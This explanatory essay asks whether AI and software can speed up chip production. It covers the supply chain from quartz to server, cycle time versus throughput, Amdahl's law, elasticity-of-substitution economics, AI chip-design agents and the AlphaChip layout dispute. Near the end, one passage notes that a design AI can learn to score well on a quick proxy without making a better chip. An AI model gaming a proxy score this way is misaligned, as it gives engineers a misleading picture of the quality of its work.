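# Can software and AI speed up the production of chips and other hardware?

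## What has to happen before an AI chip exists, and what would count as speeding it up?

An AI accelerator is a package of computer chips that does the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. Production starts at quartz quarries and metal mines, continues through furnaces, chemical plants and some of the most expensive factories in the world, and ends at a rack of servers in a data centre. Each additional accelerator has to go through all of these stages, whereas a company can copy a finished program to a million machines in an afternoon.

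AI accelerators are scarce. In June 2026, C.C. Wei, who runs the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told shareholders that "it will be a long time before we can meet customer demand" (Thubron, *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*). Analysts commonly estimate that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. Whether better software, automation and AI could speed up production therefore matters to chip buyers now. It also matters to forecasts of economic growth. Some writers expect automated industry to double in size in about a year, while others expect the slowest physical step to hold everything back. Both forecasts depend on how the production chain works and on which meaning of "faster" is used.

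### From quartz to a blank wafer

Smelters make silicon by heating quartz with carbon in electric furnaces, where the carbon removes the oxygen. The resulting metallurgical-grade silicon is 98–99% pure, according to the metals consultancy SFA (Oxford), which is pure enough for aluminium alloys but far too impure for chips. Chemical plants then turn the silicon into a gas, distil it and deposit it as polysilicon. Solar panels need six to nine nines of purity, and electronics need nine to eleven, which means at most about one foreign atom in a billion. Smelting takes hours, and growing the polysilicon takes days. China made 79.4% of the world's polysilicon in 2021, according to Fastmarkets' *IRA, energy transition to spur Western silicon metal production and consumption*. That figure includes solar-grade polysilicon, so it is a poor guide to who makes the electronic grade, of which German,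 American and Japanese firms are large suppliers.

Crystal growers melt the polysilicon in a crucible at more than 1,400°C, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull it up while rotating it, so that a single cylindrical crystal solidifies beneath it. Each pull takes a few days. The crucible, which is used once and discarded, has to be nearly as clean as the melt because impurities in its walls would leach into the silicon. Crucibles are made from high-purity quartz, which contains less than 100 parts per million of impurities, and USGS's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) lists two American producers, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Spruce Pine supplies roughly 70–90% of the quartz for these crucibles, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing*. Sibelco and TQC in the United States and Pacific Quartz in China together accounted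 for about 85% of 2023 shipments of high-purity quartz for all uses, according to *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* by the consultancy CRU.

Saws cut the crystal into wafers, thin discs usually 300 mm across, which are then polished flat enough to print circuits on. The sawing, polishing and checking take some weeks. Two Japanese firms, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead wafer production.

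Meanwhile, other mines and refineries supply the metals for a chip's wiring and for the machines that make it. BRG's *When the Chips Are Down* describes a stack of separate inputs, including minerals, gases, chemicals, quartz and tools, rather than a single line from mine to chip. China is strong in several of these, including gallium and some rare earths, but doesn't control the whole stack. Metal from a working mine typically reaches a chip factory's suppliers within weeks or months, but a new mine has a lead time of years. Lead time is the time from deciding on or ordering something to its first useful output.

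### Through the fab

Someone has to design a chip before a factory can make it. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading accelerators, and all four are moving them to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. (The "nanometre" label names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) Designing a complex modern chip takes hundreds of engineers several years, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

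The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Most fabs are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and mainland China. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film and then with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit onto it. Chemicals or gases etch away the unprotected areas and clean the surface, and ions fired at the wafer change the electrical properties of the exposed areas. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, and a similar cycle adds the metal connections between transistors. The whole process takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product, according to BCG and SIA. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

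Cycle time here means the time from when a wafer enters the fab to when it leaves. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) divides it into processing, waiting and transport. *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from the electronic components trade body ECIA, identifies waiting between steps as the biggest source of delay. In 2021, BCG and SIA put the average cycle time at 12 weeks, and at 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days, or about 17 weeks, as typical for 2-nanometre wafers. ECIA's rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days for each mask layer (one turn of the loop), and the most complex processors and memory chips have a hundred layers or more. About three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for fabs in general, but four months is safer for an AI accelerator.

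Throughput is how many units a factory finishes in a given period. It doesn't measure how long each unit takes to make. TSMC's lines for 3-nanometre chips could reach 180,000 wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026).

The wafer count is also not the chip count, because some chips on every wafer fail. The share that work is the yield. Nvidia's H100, a large accelerator from 2022, has a main chip of 814 square millimetres, and about 60 of that size fit on a wafer. If 45 of them work, the yield is 75%. Raising it to 90% would give 54 good chips, a fifth more, from the same wafer and the same machines. (The yields here are only illustrative.)

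### From finished wafer to server

An accelerator also needs memory beside its processor, and that memory has its own production chain. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it, with shares of about 55%, 25% and 20%, according to *Five Fun HBM Facts* by mkwsemiconductors. HBM wafers go through a similar number of steps to processor wafers, so they also spend months in a fab. The memory maker then stacks the chips, and packages and tests each stack as one unit before shipping it.

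TrendForce (2025) describes the yield of the vertical connections as a critical bottleneck once a stack reaches 12 or 16 layers. If each layer has a 99% chance of coming out right, a stack of 8 succeeds about 92% of the time and a stack of 16 about 85%. The Decoder reports that HBM also takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. Nearly all high-end accelerators use CoWoS, a TSMC packaging technique. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes the H100 as having a processor in the centre and six memory positions around it. All seven pieces sit on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them, and the slab sits on a larger base that connects the package to a circuit board. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting up the processor wafer takes one to four weeks, and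 that packaging, final assembly and test then take about eight weeks. A failure at this stage can mean scrapping a good processor along with good memory.

Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese (such as Foxconn and Quanta), then mount the packages on boards, add networking, power supply and cooling, and test the assembled rack. This usually takes some more weeks.

A chip spends four months in the fab and two to three months in testing and packaging, for a total of six to seven months. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives a slightly lower estimate of four to six months for fabrication and packaging together. TSMC also asks customers to pay for capacity about six months before manufacturing starts, so a chip designer may have to commit a full year before delivery.

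### Four meanings of "faster"

Speeding up chip production with AI may mean making better chips in the same factories. A new design or an improved process can get more computation from the same number of wafers. For example, TSMC's N2P, a variant of its 2-nanometre process, offers 5% more performance for the same power.

They may instead mean more output from existing factories, through higher yield or higher utilisation (machines standing idle less often). Will Hunt, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said higher utilisation was the way to increase output during the 2021 chip shortage, though utilisation was already high.

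A third possibility is to build new capacity faster. The industry association SEMI expects the world's advanced capacity to grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, about 14% a year. At that rate, capacity doubles in a little over five years.

Last, the word can refer to the delivery of a single unit, which is a matter of cycle time. People easily mistake this for more output, and a small example shows why they should not. Take a fab whose slowest group of machines can handle 25,000 wafers a month, and suppose that each wafer spends four months inside. The number of wafers in the building is throughput multiplied by cycle time:

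25,000 wafers a month × 4 months = 100,000 wafers

Now better scheduling removes much of the waiting, and the cycle time falls to two months:

25,000 wafers a month × 2 months = 50,000 wafers

The fab finishes 300,000 wafers a year in both cases, because shorter queues don't make the slowest machines work any faster. Customers do get each order two months sooner. Engineers also see the result of a correction two months sooner, which over time may raise the yield and therefore the output. The size of that effect depends on how much is still wrong with the process.

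Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to enter the market for the most advanced chips, promises a cycle time of 50 days, where 120 is typical, and 15 days for urgent orders. It plans to do this by processing wafers one at a time at every step, while other fabs run some steps in batches. In support, slides by Ishimaru of Rapidus cite a simulation from 2000 in which cycle time fell by roughly 40–60%, depending on how many wafers travelled together. But some tools handle fewer wafers this way and production costs more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. A fab could therefore deliver each wafer sooner but finish fewer of them. Nobody can check Rapidus's results yet, because the company had published no yield figure and signed no volume customer by July 2026, and it plans mass production only for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus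 fab roadmap examined*.

The two measures can also improve together. TSMC reports that its largest fabs, those with over 100,000 wafers a month, have the shortest cycle times.

The same distinction applies to building fabs. If a company that opens two fabs a year learns to build each in half the time, each fab will open sooner after the decision to build it. But the company will still open two a year unless it uses the freed crews and money to start more. A company can also add capacity faster by building more fabs at once, even if each takes as long as before. TSMC is doing this with its 2-nanometre process, which it aims to put into mass production at five facilities in the first year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

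### Three ways for software to help

**AI that designs and plans** takes in information and produces more of it, such as circuit layouts, test programs and construction schedules. It can be very fast because it doesn't have to move any material. TSMC now offers an "AI Design Kit", which Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*, describes as agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, collects some vendors' claims about such tools, including one that a checking loop shrank from five weeks to under a day. Wang seems right to caution that these claims describe selected tasks and that none measures the schedule of a whole chip.

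Even for a single task, the reported gain depends on what is measured. Preparing a mask, the plate that holds the pattern for one layer, takes enormous computation. Nvidia, TSMC and the software firm Synopsys reported speedups of roughly 40 to 60 times in parts of that work, according to Wang. IT-Online's *TSMC uses Nvidia for design and manufacture* (2026) gives the benefit at TSMC as a 20–50% improvement in cost effectiveness or cycle time at the same cost of ownership. Neither gain comes from the lithography machine printing faster. Both figures could be right, since the first measures the speed of particular computations and the second measures what TSMC gets for its money.

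**AI that controls existing machines or directs workers** acts directly on production, using the equipment and people already there. TSMC uses it to adjust process settings, schedule wafers through the fab and spot defects, according to IT-Online. It should mainly affect output and cycle time. The gains can be real but modest. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that found about 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses.

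Using AI to direct workers could help more where crews have less experience. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that builds fabs, said in Semiconductor Digest that construction drawings in Taiwan leave out half of what Western ones contain, because crews there do the work every day and already know it. An AI that guided less experienced crews through each task might supply some of that knowledge. Blaschitz did not propose this, but he did suggest testing a digital copy of the fab before building the real one, which is part of planning.

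**AI that controls robots in place of manual labour** would speed up production the most, but it is the least developed. Advanced fabs already move their wafers automatically, so robots could help more in mines, machine maintenance and, above all, construction. Building one large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, by Blaschitz's figures. Crews lay 5,600 miles of cable, pour 785,000 cubic yards of concrete and install some 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for supplies such as power, gases and water. Robots that could do this work would ease the shortage of skilled builders and could work through the night. Construction would still have to wait for the concrete to set and for ASML to deliver its machines.

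## Why can a very fast step leave the whole process slow?

Faster planning can help builders only so much if they still have to wait for concrete to set and for ASML to deliver a machine. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect, because some parts of any program still have to run one step at a time. His reasoning applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't, so it can also be used to work out how much time faster planning can save builders.

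Call the time for the whole job 1, and let p be the share of it that goes on the part that will get faster. If that part becomes s times faster, it takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole process. Consider a hypothetical 36-month project with 12 months of thinking work (design, planning, paperwork) followed by 24 months of building and testing. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 1.2 + 24 = 25.2 months, a speedup of 36/25.2 = 1.43. If the thinking takes no time, the project still takes 24 months, which is only 1.2 months less, and the speedup is 1.5. Halving the building and testing time without AI would also shorten the project to 24 months.

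The law assumes that the rest of the job takes as long as before, which may be too pessimistic. Better plans contain fewer mistakes for the builders to fix. If they cut the building and testing from 24 months to 18, infinitely fast thinking would give a speedup of 2. The answer also depends on what counts as thinking. If six of the 24 months are spent waiting for an official to read an application, and that reading counts as thinking, then p is a half and the limit is again 2. People who agree on the formula can still disagree a lot about what AI could do for hardware, because they disagree about p.

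### The critical path

In Amdahl's law, the total time is the sum of the parts, as if each part started only after the one before had finished. In most projects, some tasks run at the same time, so the project's length depends on the longest chain of tasks in which each must finish before the next can start. Project managers call this chain the critical path.

Suppose a company wants a new production line (the numbers are again invented). Designing the building takes 6 months and putting it up takes 14, so it is ready after 20 months. A machine ordered on the first day arrives after 18 months. Once the building is ready, installing and testing the machine takes another 10 months, so the line opens after 30.

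Now AI cuts the design work from 6 months to 1. The building is ready after 15 months, but the machine still arrives in month 18, so the line opens after 28 months. Saving five months of design brings the opening forward by only two months. The machine's delivery is now on the critical path, so using robots to halve the construction time wouldn't change the opening date.

Bottlenecks in output move in the same way. If the slowest group of machines in a fab can handle 25,000 wafers a month and the next slowest 28,000, doubling the capacity of the slowest group raises output by only 12%. The company may then relieve the next bottleneck too, but each one takes time and money, and some are much harder to relieve than others.

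### How well one input can replace another

In these examples, no amount of planning could make up for a missing machine, but real producers can often substitute some of one input for another. A chipmaker short of machine time, for instance, can put more engineers on raising the yield. Economists measure how far this is possible with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At 0, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At any value below 1, a scarce input limits output however plentiful the others are.

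The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For a cognitive input C and a physical input P, it is

Y = (a × C^r + (1 − a) × P^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, a is the weight on cognitive input and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Give the two inputs equal weights and start with one unit of each, so that output is also 1. Then raise C to 10 and leave P at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

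Y = 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1/0.55 = 1.82

At an elasticity of exactly 1, r is zero and the formula breaks down, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into Y = C^0.5 × P^0.5. Output is then the square root of 10, or about 3.2. The same calculation at other elasticities gives:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive input | Output with unlimited cognitive input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
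| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

The calculation for an elasticity of 0.5 has the same form as Amdahl's law, with p = 0.5 and s = 10. When the elasticity is below 1, there is always a ceiling on the gain from more thinking, and at low elasticities a tenfold increase already comes close to it.

Each further doubling of cognitive input also adds less to output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the first doubling adds 33%, while a doubling from 10 to 20 times the starting level adds less than 5%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for the same pattern in AI research. In its model, better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, but this effect can weaken if human labour, computing power or data become scarce. A large benefit from the first AI tools in a factory is therefore weak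 evidence about how much the tenth generation will add.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied this reasoning to whole economies. He calls the scarce tasks "weak links", an idea that goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity and computers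 spread.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft dated March 2026, turn this into a model. The economy consists of many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. The elasticity between tasks is below 1. Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if machines did some of the tasks with infinite productivity. In the CES function, an infinite input raised to a negative power is zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum and only the others limit output. If the automated tasks made up a share s of GDP beforehand, output rises by a factor of

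(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the economy about 2% larger. Jones and Tonetti also consider the case of cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by slightly less than a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75. The conclusion that AI will have modest effects therefore depends heavily on the elasticity.

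The evidence for that number is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has increased enormously. One would expect such a fall if the elasticity is below 1, because the price of an increasingly plentiful input then falls faster than its use grows.

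This makes a value below 1 likely for the economy as a whole, but doesn't establish how far below. With a third of GDP automated, the formula gives a gain of 19% at 0.3 and almost 160% at 0.7. These estimates also don't measure how well engineering work can replace machine time in a fab. Estimates for a single industry can also depend heavily on the model used. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity between computing power and research labour at four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but the elasticity is about zero in a model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

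Jones and Tonetti's historical work is perhaps more useful for thinking about factories. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but had kept improving the machines for tasks already automated, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. (Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined.) Weak links limit the gains from improving machines for the same tasks, and most growth came from automating tasks people had previously done. The 87% is rough because they had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks were automated in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". At an elasticity of 0.1, the figure is 57%.

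In this model, weak links delay explosive growth but don't rule it out. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, income in the equations becomes infinite around 2060, which shouldn't be taken as a literal forecast. Even then, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Much of that gap comes from assuming that automation will happen earlier, which is compatible with Jones's formula.

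### Small costs and physical shortages

There is a good argument that a scarce but cheap input can't hold back an expensive product for long, because the producer can always outbid other users. If an input makes up 1% of a chipmaker's costs and its price rises tenfold, total costs rise by only 9% (from 100 to 99 + 10 = 109). Companies that are already queuing for AI accelerators would probably pay that.

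A theorem Charles Hulten proved in 1978 supports this way of counting. In an efficient and competitive economy, a small percentage change in one producer's productivity changes total output by that percentage times the producer's sales as a share of GDP. For example, if oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 0.02%. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains why the details of the supply chain don't affect this result. Under perfect competition, every user values the last barrel of oil at the same market price, so moving a barrel from one user to another produces no net gain or loss.

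But Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so the theorem gives the same loss for both if their productivity falls by the same amount. Few people would expect equal losses from a large fall, because shoppers can go to another store, whereas most factories can't run without power.

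Using the initial sales share goes wrong for a large shock because the share changes during the shock. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, so a further loss of oil did four times as much damage at the end as it would have done at the start. A rough correction is to use the average of the two shares, 5%, instead of the initial 2%. Baqaee and Farhi's own calculation raises the estimated cost of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

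The CES function shows how large the error in Hulten's approximation can be. If an input makes up 1% of costs and 90% of its supply disappears while the other inputs stay the same, Hulten's approximation gives an output loss of about 2%. The CES function gives about 8% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 39% at 0.3. At an elasticity of zero, output falls by the full 90%.

The calculation with the tenfold price rise leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that buyers can still get the input if they pay ten times as much. At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold rise relative to other inputs is enough to balance demand with a supply that has fallen by 90%. At 0.5, the price would have to rise a hundredfold. At zero, no price would be enough, since a higher price affects which fabs get the remaining material but doesn't create any more. Chipmakers can still outbid other industries that use the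 same material, which is why the 2026 helium shortage was a less clear-cut case than a shortage of something only fabs use.

Baqaee and Farhi also find that industries are usually hard to replace but that firms within an industry are often good substitutes for each other, so losing one supplier among many does less harm than losing a whole sector. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so losing it would mean losing the whole sector. They also find that hard-to-replace inputs magnify losses and dampen gains. A large improvement in design software would therefore add less to output than the software's initial share of costs suggests, while an equally large setback at ASML would reduce output by more than ASML's share suggests.

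### One year and ten years

The main reply to all of these bottleneck arguments is that people adapt to shortages. High prices encourage buyers to recycle the material or redesign the product around a substitute, and encourage other companies to open new mines and factories. Most of these changes take longer than a year, so the elasticity of substitution should be higher over ten years than over one, and a production process that looks rigid today may turn out to be fairly flexible.

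The difference can be very large. Suppose that half the supply of an input with a 1% cost share disappears. If the elasticity is 0.1 in the first year, output falls by 18%. If it has risen to 0.7 ten years later, output is less than 1% below where it would have been, even though none of the lost supply has come back. (Both elasticities are invented, but they are not outlandish. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies of short-run disruptions that find values close to zero.)

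Oil is an encouraging precedent. Its sales fell from almost 8% of world GDP in 1980 to about 4% in 1982 and 1% in 1999. New oil fields, more efficient cars and power stations that switched to other fuels all contributed, but so did the recession of the early 1980s. Oil's share was back at about 4% in 2007.

Research can respond to shortages too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks, when in practice people would have intense incentives to work on the bottleneck tasks in particular. This criticism seems right. If design becomes nearly free and EUV machines remain scarce, a company will earn much more from a way to print more wafers per machine than from still faster design. Coey also suggests that AI could make people more productive at the bottleneck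 tasks without replacing them. He concedes that he has proposed these extensions but not modeled them, so he doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be.

The elasticity may also stay below 1 even after decades of adaptation. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the growing weight of slowly improving sectors reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points, despite plenty of time for substitution. Conversable Economist adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics can also be weak links. Supply responds least when the scarce material is a by-product of producing something else. Helium comes from natural gas, and a gas company won't usually open a new field for the helium alone.

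The ten-year elasticity also helps less when demand grows faster. If a new mine takes ten years to open, that may be soon enough for an industry that doubles once in a decade, but an industry that doubles every year would need about a thousand times as much material by then. AI could shorten the search for a substitute, since part of that search is thinking work, but a factory would still have to test the substitute in production and wait for someone to make enough of it.

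## How much can AI improve chips through better design and research?

Chip design involves less physical work than almost any other part of making hardware, and a better design doesn't need a new factory, because a fab prints whatever pattern is on its masks. If designers get 30% more useful computing out of each wafer, that adds as much computing as two years of the growth SEMI expects in advanced capacity. The gain applies only to new chips, and the extra speed is wasted unless the memory beside the processor can keep up.

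Research on how to make chips takes longer to have an effect than work on chip design. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes this comparison in its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Fabs can often start printing a new design without delay, but ASML has to build an improved EUV machine, and a chipmaker has to install it, before the machine can print chips.

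### From an idea to the first chips

Architects first decide which blocks a chip should have and how data moves between them. Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like software code but describes circuits that all run at once. Verification engineers look for errors, layout tools place the circuits and route the wires, and other software turns the layout into masks. A leading-edge design usually takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026).

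The three work at Verkor, a company that is building an AI agent to do all of these steps. They gave the agent a 219-word request for a simple processor core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. Within 12 hours it had produced layouts ready to send to a fab. The best version should run at 1.48 GHz, slightly below their 1.6 GHz target, and they rate it as roughly equal to an Intel Celeron from 2011. Without its caches, the core is so small that about 290,000 copies would fit in the area of an H100's main chip. Verkor used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process, and it does not report having manufactured the chip.

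The agent struggled with **architecture**. At one point, when the core missed its timing target, the agent began rebuilding the whole pipeline (the stages each instruction passes through) before looking for a simpler explanation. It sometimes produced a much slower core if the request didn't limit clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems. AI has done better on narrower questions. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which language models propose code changes and automatic tests score them. It helped find better rules for what a cache should keep, in two days instead of months, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), which doesn't give the resulting gain in speed.

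The evidence on **writing the logic** is mixed. *LACE* (2026), an August paper on adding instructions to existing processors, reports that none of the recent methods it reviews can yet generate a whole processor with a high success rate. One open-source core takes up more than 243,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and some models can take in only 128,000 at a time. Verkor's result is consistent with this, because a single success doesn't establish a high success rate. Krishna and colleagues say that their agent also fixed problems in a much larger processor, but they publish no figures for that. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites a follow-up from Verkor in which an agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

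AlphaEvolve has made smaller changes, but to chips that a company plans to use. It rewrote the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, the company's own AI accelerator, to remove unnecessary bits. Google put the change into an upcoming TPU, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, and its chief scientist Jeff Dean described a "counterintuitive" circuit, possibly the same one, that had gone into the next generation. Google hasn't said how much faster the whole chip became, and AlphaEvolve's software results suggest that improving one part may do little for the whole. AlphaEvolve sped up one important piece of code for training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, but total training time fell by only 1%. By Amdahl's law, that code must have taken only about 5% of the training time.

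**Verification** is often more than half the cost of a design, so it is a better target for AI than writing code. Verkor's agent checked its core against Spike, a simulator that gives the correct result of every RISC-V instruction. When the two disagreed, the agent traced the signals back to the cause. In one case, the core was still executing instructions it should have discarded after a jump. This method suits processors unusually well because they already have reference models like Spike. For a new kind of accelerator, someone has to write the reference model first, and an AI that misunderstands the specification could make the same mistake in both the design and the test.

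**Mask preparation** needs so much computation because light spreads out on its way from the mask to the wafer. A mask with exactly the shapes in the design would print rounded corners and lines of the wrong width. Computational lithography corrects for this with software that simulates what a mask would print, compares the result with the design, shifts the edges of the shapes and repeats until the match is close enough. A large chip has billions of shapes, and the work divides well among graphics processors, which explains the large speedups that Nvidia and its partners reported. Substrate, a company developing lithography technology, made its simulations several times faster with AlphaEvolve, according to Google DeepMind. Getting masks two weeks earlier makes the chip arrive at most two weeks earlier, so the extra speed may be better used to simulate larger areas in more detail. This would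 make masks more accurate, which could raise the yield.

**First silicon**, the first working wafers of a new design, takes as long to make as any other wafer. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with agents will finish the most complex designs in 3–6 months. If design time falls from 24 months to 4.5, while fabrication, packaging and testing still take 6.5, the time from idea to first chips falls from 30.5 months to 11, a speedup of 2.8. If the first chips have a bug that needs new masks and a full new set of wafers, the totals rise to 37 and 17.5 months, and the speedup falls to 2.1. Companies often keep some wafers half-finished so that they can fix a wiring mistake without starting again. Better verification would therefore save more time at this stage than anything AI could do after the wafers come back. The prediction comes from Verkor, which has a design agent to sell and hasn't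 yet shown a commercial chip made this way.

Cheaper design may matter as much as faster design. Many applications are too small to repay a $400 million design cost, so they run on general-purpose processors. A chip specialised for one type of AI model can get more computing out of each wafer, but its designers are betting that people will still want that type of model when the chip arrives. That bet is safer if design takes six months instead of two years.

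### The AlphaChip dispute

AI researchers have made bold claims about chip layout for longer than about any other design step. The best-known claim, which outsiders have found very hard to check, is about macro placement, or deciding where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays. The positions of these blocks affect the length of the wires, and so the chip's speed and power use.

In June 2021 a Google team described a method for laying out chips in *Nature*. An AI agent places one block at a time, other software then places the small cells, and the agent receives a score that combines estimated wire length, density and congestion. Over many attempts it learns to score better. The team wrote that in under six hours the method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google now calls it AlphaChip.

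Google hadn't released all the code and data, so outsiders couldn't simply repeat the work. In 2022 another group at Google concluded that simulated annealing did better. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer of the harmful ones over time. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, also found annealing better, in tests they have since repeated and extended. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, compared both sets of results and concluded that Google's method was slower than annealing and commercial software, and gave worse layouts than either of them or human designers. That September *Nature* flagged doubts about Google's paper and withdrew a commentary on it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). Two of the researchers behind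 the paper replied that Google had manufactured chips with these layouts, which was more validation than almost any paper offers.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that Cheng and colleagues hadn't first trained the system on other chips, had used too little computing power, may have stopped training too early and had tested it on outdated manufacturing technology. The first objection was serious, because a method that learns from earlier chips should do better on later ones. The paper also accuses Markov of not disclosing that he had co-written one of the papers he reviewed. Markov worked for Synopsys, a competitor, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

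Cheng and colleagues then reran the tests with a version of AlphaChip that Google had released in August 2024, already trained on 20 blocks from its TPUs. They doubled the recommended amount of training and added test designs in 7-nanometre technology. Across nine combinations of design and technology, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, while AlphaChip did better on one common measure of timing in six. On the two larger designs, human layouts were better overall in five of six cases. On one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours (counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones), annealing used about 900, and a commercial tool used fewer than three.

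They also found that, among good layouts, the score AlphaChip learns to improve had a rank correlation of only 0.4 with final wire length and below 0.1 with both measures of timing. An AI can therefore learn to score very well without making a better chip. The same could happen with any design agent that learns from a quick estimate because the full check takes too long.

Google and its critics can both be right about different things. Google has used AlphaChip in its TPUs and Axion processors, which shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture but not that another tool would have done worse. The public tests can't measure how well AlphaChip works inside Google with all of Google's training data. Patrick Madden, another critic, argues in Communications of the ACM that Google could end the dispute by running the public benchmarks itself. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew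 of no successful published reproduction by outsiders. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the score from experts' layouts instead, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

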